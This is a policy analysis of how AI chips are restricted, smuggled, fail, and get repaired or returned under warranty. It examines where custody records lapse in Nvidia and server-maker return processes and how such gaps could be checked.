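# Repair, refurbishment and warranty returns of AI chips: where custody is lost and how it could be checked

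## How AI chips are sold, restricted and smuggled

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the ones buyers want most. Like other hardware under heavy load, they break down, and their owners then return them to the manufacturer for repair or exchange, take them to an independent workshop, or sell them to a refurbisher.

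Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China and certain other destinations. A restricted chip is one that needs such a licence, or an exception to the requirement, before it can go there. Diversion means moving a restricted chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not cover, and deliberate diversion is commonly called smuggling. Most screening takes place at the time of sale. A repair comes months or years later, sometimes in another country, and can leave the data centre with a different unit from the one on the original invoice. Repairs might therefore weaken the controls, or they might give investigators a second chance to check chips that the first screening missed, depending largely on who keeps which records.

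### Chips, modules, cards, servers and racks

Strictly speaking, the chip is the processor itself. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes it to Nvidia's design, and a packaging step joins it to stacks of fast memory. Data centres handle the resulting package only when it is mounted on a module, which is a replaceable unit with its own power circuitry and connectors, or on a card that fits a standard slot in an ordinary server. Nvidia sold the H100, its leading AI chip of 2022 and 2023, in both forms.

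An AI server typically holds eight modules on a shared baseboard, plus central processors, network adapters, power supplies and fans. A rack is a cabinet of servers. Some recent designs are sold as a whole rack, such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled cabinet.

Repair happens at all of these levels. A workshop with the right equipment can replace a component on a module, a technician in the data centre can swap the module, and a manufacturer can take back a whole server. Modules, cards and servers each have their own serial numbers, and a swap at one level doesn't change the numbers above it. A server with three of its eight modules replaced keeps the same chassis number, so an inspector who reads only the chassis label won't detect the replacements.

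### The chain of sale

When Nvidia ships an H200 module, the H100's successor with more memory, its records link the module's serial number to the buyer, usually a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The server maker installs the module, gives the finished server its own serial number, and records which modules it contains. It may then sell the server directly to a data centre or pass it to a distributor, who may pass it to a reseller. These intermediaries mostly handle sealed crates. They tend to record the server's serial number and have no reason to look up those of the eight modules inside. The data-centre operator enters the server in an asset register, and its management software can read the modules' serial numbers while the server is running.

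A sale can go through without anyone knowing the whole chain. Nvidia knows which module it sold and who first bought it. The server maker knows which server the module went into and who paid for that server. Only the operator knows which room the server is in.

A Taiwanese indictment shows how such a chain can look complete on paper but be false. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and two Supermicro employees, over servers containing the B300, a chip that US rules bar from sale to China. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), company staff must inspect a customer's site in person if it buys more than eight high-end AI servers. The group allegedly got around this check by making it appear that Flying Tiger, the supposed end user, had room for the machines at a Taiwanese data centre. According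 to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia senior manager caught up in alleged AI chip smuggling to China*, Nvidia and Supermicro employees took part in the inspection, Chang told Nvidia executives that it was complete, and Supermicro sold Flying Tiger 130 servers, which arrived in three batches.

ABC News reports that 74 of them reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The authorities stopped the other 56 before they left Taiwan. The charges are forgery and breach of trust, and prosecutors want five years in prison for Chang. No court has yet tested the allegations, and nobody has accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

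The 74 servers would hold 592 AI chips at the usual eight modules each. On paper, all of them belonged to a customer in Taiwan. If one had failed, a warranty claim in Flying Tiger's name would have matched the sales record. Neither account of the case mentions such a claim, but the possibility of one is the reason returns deserve attention.

### What the United States restricts

The US government first restricted Nvidia's AI chip exports to China on 26 August 2022, when it told the company that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell the A100 and the newer H100 there. In October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued general rules on advanced computing chips. Their stated purpose was to cut China off from chips that could serve "military modernization", nuclear weapons development and surveillance (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted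 texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, because link speed was one of the criteria in the 2022 rules. In October 2023 BIS replaced that criterion with measures of raw processing power, and the A800 and H800 became restricted too. Nvidia then designed the H20, with much less processing power, to fit under the new limits. The Trump administration halted its export in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

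The H200 is well above the limits, but in December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it reviews licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. Beijing was also holding back imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but in August it let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), each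 company's US-licensed allowance was up to 100,000 units, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any. The halt covers both the H200 and the H20, which are Hopper chips. Kress gave no reason for it. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, returned as chief executive later that month, and ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), published on 1 December, mentions the halt but no resumption.

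Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, includes the B200, the B300 and the GB300 rack. The United States has not opened a comparable route to China for these chips. In mid-November it also placed new restrictions on advanced US chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Export rules may therefore apply to a chip that never enters China.

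Changing export rules have left mainland China with a mixed stock of Nvidia hardware. A100s that arrived before 26 August 2022 are there lawfully, as are A800s and H800s that arrived before October 2023 and H20s and H200s imported under licence. Smuggled units of the same models may be in use alongside them. A repairer cannot tell from the model alone whether an H200 was smuggled, and would have to check its serial number against a sales record. For a B300 the model is enough, because there is no lawful way to bring one in.

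### How much smuggling there is

Nvidia has long maintained that smuggling is marginal. In October 2026 it called the trade "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. It was responding to a finding by Lava, an Israeli security firm, which had spotted 32 B300s, enough to fill four servers, in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Lava could not say where the chips physically were, and an outside scan of one company's network is weak evidence of whether the total is large or small.

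The same article cites a 2025 report that Chinese companies had smuggled in $1 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips in three months. That is around two-fifths of what Nvidia sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026. This comparison is more relevant than one with Nvidia's total revenue, because export controls aim to limit what China has. Nvidia's accounts show revenue of $46.7 billion for a single quarter of mid-2025, so the smuggled chips would come to only about 2% of it. They would probably be an even smaller share of the number of chips sold, since black-market buyers tend to pay a premium.

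Court cases suggest a trade of roughly that scale, though they are a poor basis for an estimate. In the largest, Gerut reports, US prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme in which Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, routed the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In a Florida case, prosecutors said a fake property company in Tampa served as a front for shipping 400 A100s through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts in that case, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s.

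In a third case, authorities say, three people used fake paperwork and phony buyers in Thailand to try to order 750 servers for $170 million. One supplier's compliance checks stopped the deal, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. Such checks do catch some smugglers, but court files can't show how many they miss, because smuggling that goes undetected never reaches court. The headline sums also combine goods that reached China with goods that did not.

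Evidence from the AI models themselves is no firmer. Technopolis News writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which would imply large-scale access. But it also cites an export lawyer, Dan Fisher-Owens, who thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China. Renting time on a chip in Malaysia, unlike smuggling one to Shanghai, creates no demand for repair inside China.

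By December 2026 Nvidia's position had shifted. On 1 December Huang answered questions from House lawmakers behind closed doors for more than 11 hours and conceded that some chips had ended up in China. Nvidia's defence, as summarised in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), is that it did not know. Two days later Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee and said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

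Huang's prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more guarded. It states a belief that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. This claim covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers, so it could be true even if many chips were diverted after the sale. Huang also concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and points to Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology meant to help detect it. Nvidia had already begun to tighten control over its sales. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a July report that the company had cut its list of approved buyers and sent inspectors to check that customers were genuine.

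Chips are smuggled into China, probably billions of dollars' worth, but the public evidence does not support a much more exact figure. The total matters less for repair than whether Nvidia services smuggled chips. A spokesperson told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia gives diverted systems no service or support. If that is true, every smuggled chip that breaks must either go unrepaired, be repaired outside Nvidia's network, or be returned to the official system under a false name.

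### Custody gaps

A custody gap is a period or transfer for which no reliable record shows who holds a given chip and where. The Taiwanese servers had plenty of paperwork, but it was not reliable. Gaps can also arise without any crime. For example, a failed module can sit at a freight company for weeks while the customer's register lists it as returned and the manufacturer's lists it as still with the customer. The risk is that someone can use that uncertainty to divert a chip undetected, or to give a smuggled one a false record of legitimate ownership.

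After the first sale, three flows of chips can open such gaps:

- **Manufacturer returns.** The owner sends a failed unit back under warranty and receives a repaired or different one. The replacement sometimes ships first, and for a while the customer holds two units where the sales record allows for one.
- **Independent repair.** A workshop without the manufacturer's authorisation fixes the unit, and the manufacturer may never hear of it. Workshops in Shenzhen do this for restricted Nvidia chips.
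- **Refurbishment for reuse.** Someone tests a returned or used unit, repairs it if necessary and puts it back into service or on sale, often in a different server and with a new owner.

US export rules treat some of these movements more leniently than a new sale, with exceptions for certain repairs and one-for-one replacements. How many chips take each route depends first on how often they fail.

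## Why AI chips fail and which faults can be repaired

Data-centre operators usually count a chip as failed when it stops working, whether or not anything in it is broken. A failure matters for custody only when it leads a technician to take a module out of its server, and whether that happens depends mostly on which part has gone wrong.

### Faults and their remedies

When an error occurs on an Nvidia GPU, its driver (the software through which the server controls it) writes a numbered error code to the server's log. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 B200 GPUs by the South Korean software company Lablup, matches the codes it recorded to remedies. Restarting the program is enough after an invalid memory access. A fault on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, calls for a reset of the GPU, and a GPU that has lost its connection to the server's internal bus calls for a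 reboot of the whole server. Technicians generally need spare parts only if the fault recurs or the GPU doesn't recover.

| Location of the fault | What may clear it | What it needs otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Reset or reboot, if its software has hung | New processor package or new module |
| Packaged memory | Automatic correction, or switching to spare memory rows | New processor package or new module |
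| Power components on the module | Usually nothing | Board-level work |
| Solder joints | A reset, sometimes, but the fault tends to return | Board-level work |
| Connectors | Cleaning, or removing and refitting the module | New connector or new baseboard |
| Fans, pumps and other cooling parts | Cleaning | Part swap in the data centre |

Board-level work means repairing the module's own circuit board. A technician finds the failed component, removes it with hot air and solders on a replacement, usually at a workbench outside the data centre. A fan swap leaves the module in place, so it creates no custody gap. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 report on workshops in Shenzhen, lists fan repairs as well as work on circuit boards and memory faults.

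Replacing power components is a typical board-level repair. An H100 module can draw 700 watts, which its voltage regulators have to deliver at around one volt, so they carry hundreds of amps. A competent workshop can replace a burnt-out regulator. But if the regulator fails and lets the full supply voltage through, it can destroy the processor it supplies, and replacing the regulator won't repair the module.

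Nobody can repair a dead circuit inside the processor, but many apparent processor faults are not physical. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. It counted 2,136 errors in which a small control processor on the GPU stopped responding. Nearly all of these left the GPU unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the server. The suspected causes were bugs in the control processor's built-in software and very demanding workloads. One such incident took a server out of service for 23 hours, and a reboot fixed it.

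Connections fail partly because chips heat up and cool down. The processor package and the board expand by different amounts, which strains the solder joints and contacts between them. Cui and colleagues name loose connections and contacts worn by this heating and cooling as common reasons for a GPU to drop off the bus. They also name faulty connectors and poor installation as causes of NVLink errors. Refitting the module may fix a loose contact. A cracked joint under the package is harder to fix, because the technician has to heat the whole package enough to melt its solder without damaging the chips inside.

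### Why failed memory can condemn a module

AI chips hold their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory packaged with the processor. The chip corrects a single flipped bit automatically. If two bits flip in the same piece of data, it cannot recover the original, so it replaces the faulty row with a spare. An A100 can do this for up to 512 rows. On Delta, the GPU kept running after about 71% of uncorrectable errors because of this mechanism and a second one that shuts down only the affected program.

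The spare rows eventually run out. According to Lablup, once eight rows in a single memory bank have been replaced because of uncorrectable errors, the chip sets a flag and the operator must replace the GPU. One of Lablup's GPUs failed without reaching that limit. It replaced 254 rows in 55 days, most of them in quick succession from late October 2025, and the hardware corrected every error. The GPU never logged an error code, but in November the server stopped detecting it and the operators replaced it.

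On a gaming card, each memory chip is a separate package on the circuit board, so a technician can remove one and solder on another. In an AI module, the memory stacks and the processor sit side by side on a shared base inside one package. Thousands of microscopic solder bumps hold each stack in place, and hardened resin fills the gaps between them. Removing one stack without damaging the processor or the other stacks would take a chip-packaging plant's equipment and is rarely worth attempting on a finished package.

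That leaves replacing the whole package, including a processor that may still work. The package is by far the most expensive part of the module, so a manufacturer saves little by keeping the old board. An independent workshop can't normally buy a new package and would have to take one from another broken module. When Shenzhen workshops advertise memory repair for H100s, they may mean this kind of swap, or repairs to the joints and power supply around the package. Swapping the package also gives the board a different processor from the one fitted at the factory, which complicates identification.

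The share of failures that come from memory varies widely between fleets. Lablup reproduces figures from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which memory errors made up 38.9% of faults across more than 10,000 GPUs. In Lablup's own cluster, memory errors accounted for two of 17 faults and NVLink errors for five. On Delta, memory was over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, but that comparison excludes about 38,900 memory errors, 99% of them from a single GPU.

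The H100's memory may be less reliable than that of its predecessor, the A100. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites research in which the average time between memory errors was 3.2 times shorter on H100s than on A100s. Early data from Delta's 320 H100s, which were still lightly used, included five cases in which the chip failed to replace a faulty memory row with a spare, which Cui and colleagues call unusual. If the pattern holds, a larger share of failed H100s will need a new package or a new module.

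### How often chips fail

Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model is the usual starting point for failure rates. The company used up to 16,384 H100s over 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to faulty HBM, which makes 220. As an annual rate:

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

These two causes would interrupt training about nine times a year for every 100 GPUs. The rate for all 419 interruptions, including those from software and networks, is about 17 a year for every 100 GPUs.

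In newer data from Lablup, 504 B200s had 13 GPU hardware failures in 55 days, a higher rate of about 17% a year. That rate may not be typical, because the cluster was new, the sample was small, and some servers failed repeatedly. The ten failures with error codes came from only seven servers, one of which failed three times in six weeks. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs, also found that machines with earlier faults were more likely to fail again, even after repair. That cluster's operators cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults, so the same fleet can have very different failure rates at different times.

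According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. That would be 24–60% a year, but it is unclear what the percentage is of. If it refers to servers with eight GPUs each, and every failure involved one GPU, the rate per GPU would be 3–7.5% a year. If some of the failures were in disks or network cards, it would be lower.

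### From interruptions to replacements

These rates do not show how many modules were removed from their servers. Meta did not report how many of the 220 interruptions led to a replacement. In Lablup's study, all ten failures with error codes were of types that call for a restart, a reset or a reboot, so they may not have needed a new part. The one replacement the study describes was of the GPU with 254 replaced memory rows, which never logged an error code, so a count of error codes would have missed it.

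Delta shows the same gap on a larger scale. Cui and colleagues recorded 63,253 errors on its 848 A40 and A100 GPUs. Only six GPUs had double-bit memory errors, and Cui and colleagues think operators probably replaced them. That is about 0.3% of the GPUs a year, though it covers only one type of fault, and the GPUs were in use only about half the time. Failed servers were back in service after an average of 0.3 hours (18 minutes). That is long enough for a reboot but hardly for swapping a module, so most incidents probably ended with the same hardware in place.

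Failure rates may also rise with age. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia model from 2017, for a year. They warn that used GPUs can develop more faults, so they stress-tested theirs beforehand, removed the unsuitable ones and provided 10% more than the work required. The 10% is a safety margin, not a measured failure rate.

Estimates from people who repair chips are much gloomier. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would imply that roughly 20–50% of an ageing fleet needs repair each year. But repairers mostly see chips that have broken, and their figure may include minor repairs, such as those to fans. Many of the chips they see have also run around the clock for years, perhaps with poor maintenance.

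A defensible estimate for a large, heavily used fleet is that 1% to 9% of modules are removed from their servers each year because of a fault. The 9% figure assumes that all 220 of Meta's GPU and memory interruptions ended in a replacement, which is unlikely. The true rate could still be higher, because Meta's count leaves out modules that failed acceptance tests or were removed during planned maintenance. The 1% figure is close to the annualised rate of 1.3% implied by the single replacement that Lablup describes, but one event is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The lower half of the range still seems more likely, because so many faults clear on a reset.

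In a fleet of 100,000 chips, this is between 1,000 and 9,000 modules a year, or roughly three to 25 a day. There could be more returns than different chips returned, because a module that has failed once is more likely to fail again.

### What Nvidia pays for warranty claims

Nvidia's accounts show the size of the flow in dollars. When the company sells a product under warranty, it sets aside money, called a provision, for the claims it expects. It pays claims from that money, and the remaining balance is its outstanding liability. The figures below come from Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* and cover fiscal years ending in late January. The last column compares them with revenue.

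| Fiscal year | Claims paid ($ million) | New provisions ($ million) | Liability at year end ($ million) | Claims as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 54 | 278 | 306 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | 219 | 1,203 | 1,290 | 0.17% |
| 2026 | 957 | 2,474 | 2,807 | 0.44% |

Claims grew almost eighteenfold in two years. Sales growth explains part of this. Nvidia's results for fiscal 2025 show revenue rising from $60.9 billion to $130.5 billion, and Nvidia (2026) reported $215.9 billion for the following year. Claims also lag behind sales, because a chip sold in one year may fail in the next. Even so, a growing customer base seems unlikely to explain all of the fivefold rise in claims per dollar of revenue.

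The annual report's only clue is that the new provisions related mainly to Compute & Networking, the segment that includes data-centre chips. Elsewhere in its filings, Nvidia warns investors that complex systems and rapid product changes can raise warranty costs. Brecher (2026), in *Defective graphics cards cost Nvidia 1,003% more*, reports other explanations from the trade publication Warranty Week: GPUs now run AI work around the clock, and expensive memory raises the cost of each replacement. The article also mentions a power connector that has melted on some gaming cards, but that can't account for much of the rise if most of the provisions were for data-centre products. The article's headline implies an elevenfold increase, whereas the filings show claims growing about 4.4 times in fiscal 2026.

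The quarterly pattern suggests that particular product problems played a part. Nvidia added $870 million to its provisions in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and only $220 million in the second. For the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported new provisions of $391 million, claims of $401 million and a liability of $2.94 billion. New provisions for the first half of fiscal 2027 came to $720 million, down from $1.09 billion a year earlier, although revenue had nearly doubled. A few large charges for specific faults might produce this pattern, whereas a steady decline in the reliability of all its chips would not. The filings don't identify any such charges.

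Nvidia's spending on warranty claims gives only a rough estimate of how many modules it replaced. An H100 sold for about $32,000 in 2024, according to Cao and colleagues, and Nvidia's overall gross margin of 71% implies a production cost of about $9,000. At that cost, the $957 million paid in fiscal 2026 would cover about 100,000 modules. Nvidia shipped more than three million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, and its warranty normally lasts three years, so 100,000 would be roughly 1% of the chips under warranty. The true number of modules could be well below 100,000 if claims included whole servers or the more expensive Blackwell chips, or above it if Nvidia mostly sent out refurbished units.

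If Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, as it maintains, they should add nothing to these totals. The accounts don't break claims down by unit, customer or country, so an investigator would need the records of individual returns to check this.

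## How warranty returns work and where custody lapses

Nvidia handles returns itself for DGX, its own line of complete AI servers. Most of its chips reach data centres inside other companies' servers, and customers usually deal with the server maker for those. In both cases, the checks are meant to determine whether the customer is entitled to a free repair or replacement. A company can determine that quite well without knowing where the chip is, and this causes most of the custody gaps in the process.

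### A return to Nvidia, step by step

When Nvidia fulfils an order that includes support, it emails the customer a certificate of entitlement, the record that ties a customer and a product to a right to service. According to Nvidia's guide to enterprise support, an entitlement includes a start date, an end date, a product key, the account, the product and, "when applicable", the serial number. Nvidia includes three years of support with every new DGX, but relies on the customer to register the machine and keep its details current. A certificate that lists a server's serial number need not list the eight modules inside.

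When a chip fails, the customer opens a support case, which gets its own number. Opening a case proves very little, because people without an active entitlement can do it without logging in, and anyone can look up a product's warranty status, according to Nvidia's *Enterprise Support Services*. Nvidia starts a return merchandise authorisation (RMA), its formal approval to send back a failed unit, only after one of its engineers has confirmed the entitlement and established through troubleshooting that the hardware has to come back.

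Most of the evidence for the fault comes from the customer. The checklist in Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), written for data-centre GPUs, includes two log files. One is a general report on the server and its errors, and the other comes from the Field Diagnostic, a program that tests the GPU's arithmetic, data transfers and memory. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*, a newer guide, says this test is "usually required" before an RMA. Nvidia's older *Tesla Troubleshooting Guide* says the name of the test's log file includes the board's serial number, which can tie a complaint to a particular unit.

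If a GPU is too broken to run the test, the customer describes the failure in words and explains what they did to rule out a loose cable or a badly seated board. If the diagnostic program crashes, the file name doesn't include a serial number. Nvidia therefore gets the least evidence about the most badly broken chips. It can ask for remote access to a DGX, which would make a false claim harder, but nothing on the checklist establishes which building or country the server is in.

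Once Nvidia approves the return of a DGX part, it normally ships the replacement by the next business day, often before the failed unit has left the customer, a practice called advance replacement. For an extra fee, some customers can get the part within four hours from a network of more than 50 service centres, which Nvidia's *Value Add Support Services* describes. Nvidia knows where it sent the new unit, and the carrier can confirm that the box arrived, but neither fact establishes that the unit was installed in the server named in the claim.

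The best evidence of custody in the returns process comes from having an engineer replace the module on site, because the engineer sees the failed module, the new one and the room they were in. Standard DGX support includes on-site replacement of some parts, although Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) makes such visits discretionary and limits them to places where technicians are available. If the customer does the swap, Nvidia has to rely on the customer's account. The manual for the Nvidia DGX H100 and H200 still requires customers to fit only replacements that Nvidia has supplied, so an unfamiliar serial number in one of these machines ought to raise questions.

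The customer ships the failed unit in packaging that Nvidia provides, with a return label and the RMA number. The DGX terms give the customer ten days after the replacement arrives to hand the failed unit to the carrier. With transit time added, a customer can comply with the terms and Nvidia can still be without the unit for two or three weeks. Until someone opens the box, Nvidia is also trusting that the right unit is in it. Proving that takes more than reading a label, as the next section explains.

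In other returns, the customer sends the failed unit first, and Nvidia ships a replacement after receiving it. Nvidia's *References and Guidelines* calls this a factory RMA, and Nvidia uses it for networking equipment covered only by a basic warranty. It closes a custody gap because the customer never holds both units at once, but the customer has to do without the part in the meantime. That would be expensive for an AI server that earns money every hour.

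At the depot, technicians test the unit and decide whether to repair it, scrap it or return it to stock. The DGX terms oblige Nvidia to repair or replace the product, or refund its price if neither is possible, and allow it to use new or refurbished parts. Nvidia decides what happens to the failed unit, and tracking custody from this point depends on the depot's own records. A repaired module may go out months later as another customer's replacement, and its serial number stays linked to the first buyer unless someone at the depot updates the record. It is also hard to tell a module that was scrapped from one that someone took from the scrap bin.

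### When the server maker owes the warranty

The return path is longer for an Nvidia chip in a Dell or Supermicro server. Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) cover a support package for large installations. Under these terms, Nvidia helps diagnose GPU problems, but if the hardware is at fault, the customer has to arrange the return through the server maker. Nvidia's *Product Warranties* likewise directs owners of most of its products to their distributor or reseller first.

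Before issuing an RMA number, Supermicro asks for the invoice date, invoice number, model, serial number and reason for the return, but not the address where the server is located. Its warranty applies only to the original purchaser, but smugglers can still use it through a supposed end user like Flying Tiger in the Taiwanese case, which is the original purchaser and has the invoice.

Read literally, Supermicro's standard warranty also doesn't cover the Nvidia modules, the most valuable part of the machine. It covers products that Supermicro develops and makes itself and excludes components from other suppliers. Separate terms on the invoice or in the purchase contract presumably cover the modules. For its own GPU systems, Supermicro offers three years of labour but only one year of parts and advance replacement. After that year, a customer with a failed part may have to pay for the repair,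 which makes a cheaper independent workshop more attractive.

Smaller companies can add more steps to a return. Exxact, an American firm that builds GPU servers to order, summarized 2,748 support tickets about returns in *RMA Workflow*. According to the summary, staff repeatedly needed the serial number, the shipping and return addresses and the warranty status before they could proceed. Many cases also depended on ASUS, Supermicro or another supplier. A failed GPU might pass from the operator to Exxact, then to the server maker, and finally to Nvidia, with a new RMA number each time. Tracing it later would require every company to have kept the GPU's serial number with its own reference number.

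The same summary advises staff to close a ticket only once the outcome is clear. Receipt of the failed part counts as a clear outcome, but so does delivery of the replacement, a credit, or the customer's confirmation that all is well. This is sensible customer service, but it means a ticket can close even though the failed part has not been received.

In Exxact's tickets, some systems passed every test in its workshop even though the customer had described believable symptoms. Exxact's *GPU Hardware Failure* adds that some GPUs reported as faulty recovered after someone refitted them or corrected the driver settings. Because many faults clear on a reset, some of the modules that customers return as broken will work. Some of those reported as broken but never returned must work too, and a working H100 is worth much more to a smuggler than a dead one.

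Not every server maker offers advance replacement for AI modules. MiTAC's *General Warranty* provides return-for-repair service for GPUs in the OAM format, an open standard for accelerator modules that some of Nvidia's competitors use. Customers send these GPUs straight to service centres in the United States or Taiwan. MiTAC sends no spare, but modules from customers in other countries have to cross a border twice, and US export rules limit such movements.

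### Moving and reselling a server

Nvidia's terms do not let a customer transfer an entitlement with the hardware, and for the DGX, the services end when the product goes to another party. An unauthorised second owner therefore cannot get official service in their own name. To get a warranty repair, the buyer of a diverted server has to persuade the original purchaser to make the claim, or pose as that purchaser. Both become more awkward with each claim.

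But this also hides honest second owners from Nvidia. A university that buys a three-year-old DGX from a bank gets no support by telling Nvidia about the purchase, so it has little reason to. Nvidia's record then ends with the bank, just as it would if the bank had sold the machine to a smuggler. By contrast, Dell allows transfers of the service, described below, that lets some customers keep failed GPUs. The buyer must take the whole server and both parties must follow Dell's procedure, which gives Dell a chance to learn the buyer's name.

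Customers who move a supported machine have to notify Nvidia. The rule is meant to help with delivery rather than to track custody. Nvidia needs the right address to get a part there by the next day, and the customer needs to find out whether service exists at the new site. Under the DGX terms, a customer with four-hour replacement who moves to a site without it gets the best service available there. Slower deliveries won't deter someone who has secretly moved a server from Malaysia to Shenzhen, because the replacement can still go to the registered address in Malaysia and the customer can carry it from there.

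The 2025 support package comes closer to a real check. Customers must register an installation address and review their inventory with an Nvidia account manager once a year. Nvidia may also audit them on site. A customer found to have underpaid must pay the difference, plus the cost of the audit if the shortfall exceeds 5%.

That penalty suggests the inventory is meant to find products that the customer owns but hasn't paid to support. A customer that registers 1,000 GPUs and secretly ships 200 of them to China is, by contrast, paying to support GPUs it no longer has, so it owes Nvidia nothing. An auditor who counted the GPUs would notice, but the contract gives Nvidia no financial reason to send one.

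### What happens when the failed unit doesn't come back

Suppliers that ship a replacement before getting the failed part back set a deadline for its return. The DGX terms treat a customer who misses the deadline as having bought the replacement, and Nvidia or the reseller invoices the customer at the current list price. Nvidia can also agree in writing to extend the deadline or waive the return.

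In the DGX terms, this clause applies to the whole system and its parts, and therefore to the GPUs. The 2025 support package has an almost identical clause, but it covers only networking hardware, because GPUs under that package go back through the server maker. For most AI chips, the relevant terms are the server maker's. Dell warns US customers that it may charge them or suspend their warranty service. Under its European terms for advance replacement of server parts, ASUS charges the customer and after the fourteenth day refuses to take the part back.

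| Supplier and product | When the failed unit is due | If it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, DGX systems and parts | With the carrier within 10 days of the replacement's arrival | Customer buys the replacement at list price |
| Nvidia, networking hardware in the 2025 package | With the carrier within 10 days of the replacement's arrival | Customer buys the replacement at list price |
| Supermicro, its own products | At Supermicro within 30 days of the replacement's dispatch | Customer owes the replacement's value |
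| Dell, service parts in the US | Returned within 10 days of the replacement's arrival | Dell may suspend warranty service or charge the standard price |
| ASUS, server parts in Europe | At ASUS by the fourteenth day | Customer pays, and ASUS no longer accepts the part |

In every case the immediate consequence is commercial, and none of these clauses requires anyone to find out where the missing unit is. Dell may suspend service, which hurts a customer who expects to need more repairs, but this still aims only to recover the part or the money. ASUS's rule is the worst of these for custody, because a customer who finds a mislaid part on day 15 has to keep it.

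Billing customers for failed units they keep provides some safeguard. It leaves invoices, which a manufacturer could review to see which customers had the most. Someone who keeps a failed H100 also pays the full price of a new one and ends up with one good module and one bad one. That would be pointless for a buyer who can purchase chips freely, but list price might be a bargain for one who cannot lawfully get the chip at any price, and the customer is billed without the screening that would normally precede a sale. Even if the warranty lets a customer keep both units, export law might still forbid it.

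The number of failed units outstanding depends on how many exchanges there are and how long each return takes. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and exchanges 600 of them a year, with a replacement sent in advance each time. On average:

600 / 365 × 10 ≈ 16 units outstanding if returns take 10 days

600 / 365 × 90 ≈ 148 units outstanding if returns take 90 days

An exchange rate of 6% a year is towards the high end of the 1–9% range estimated in the previous section. The table also gives results for 1% and 9%.

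| Exchanges a year, for 10,000 chips | Returned in 10 days | Returned in 30 days | Returned in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| 600 | 16 | 49 | 148 |
| 900 | 25 | 74 | 222 |

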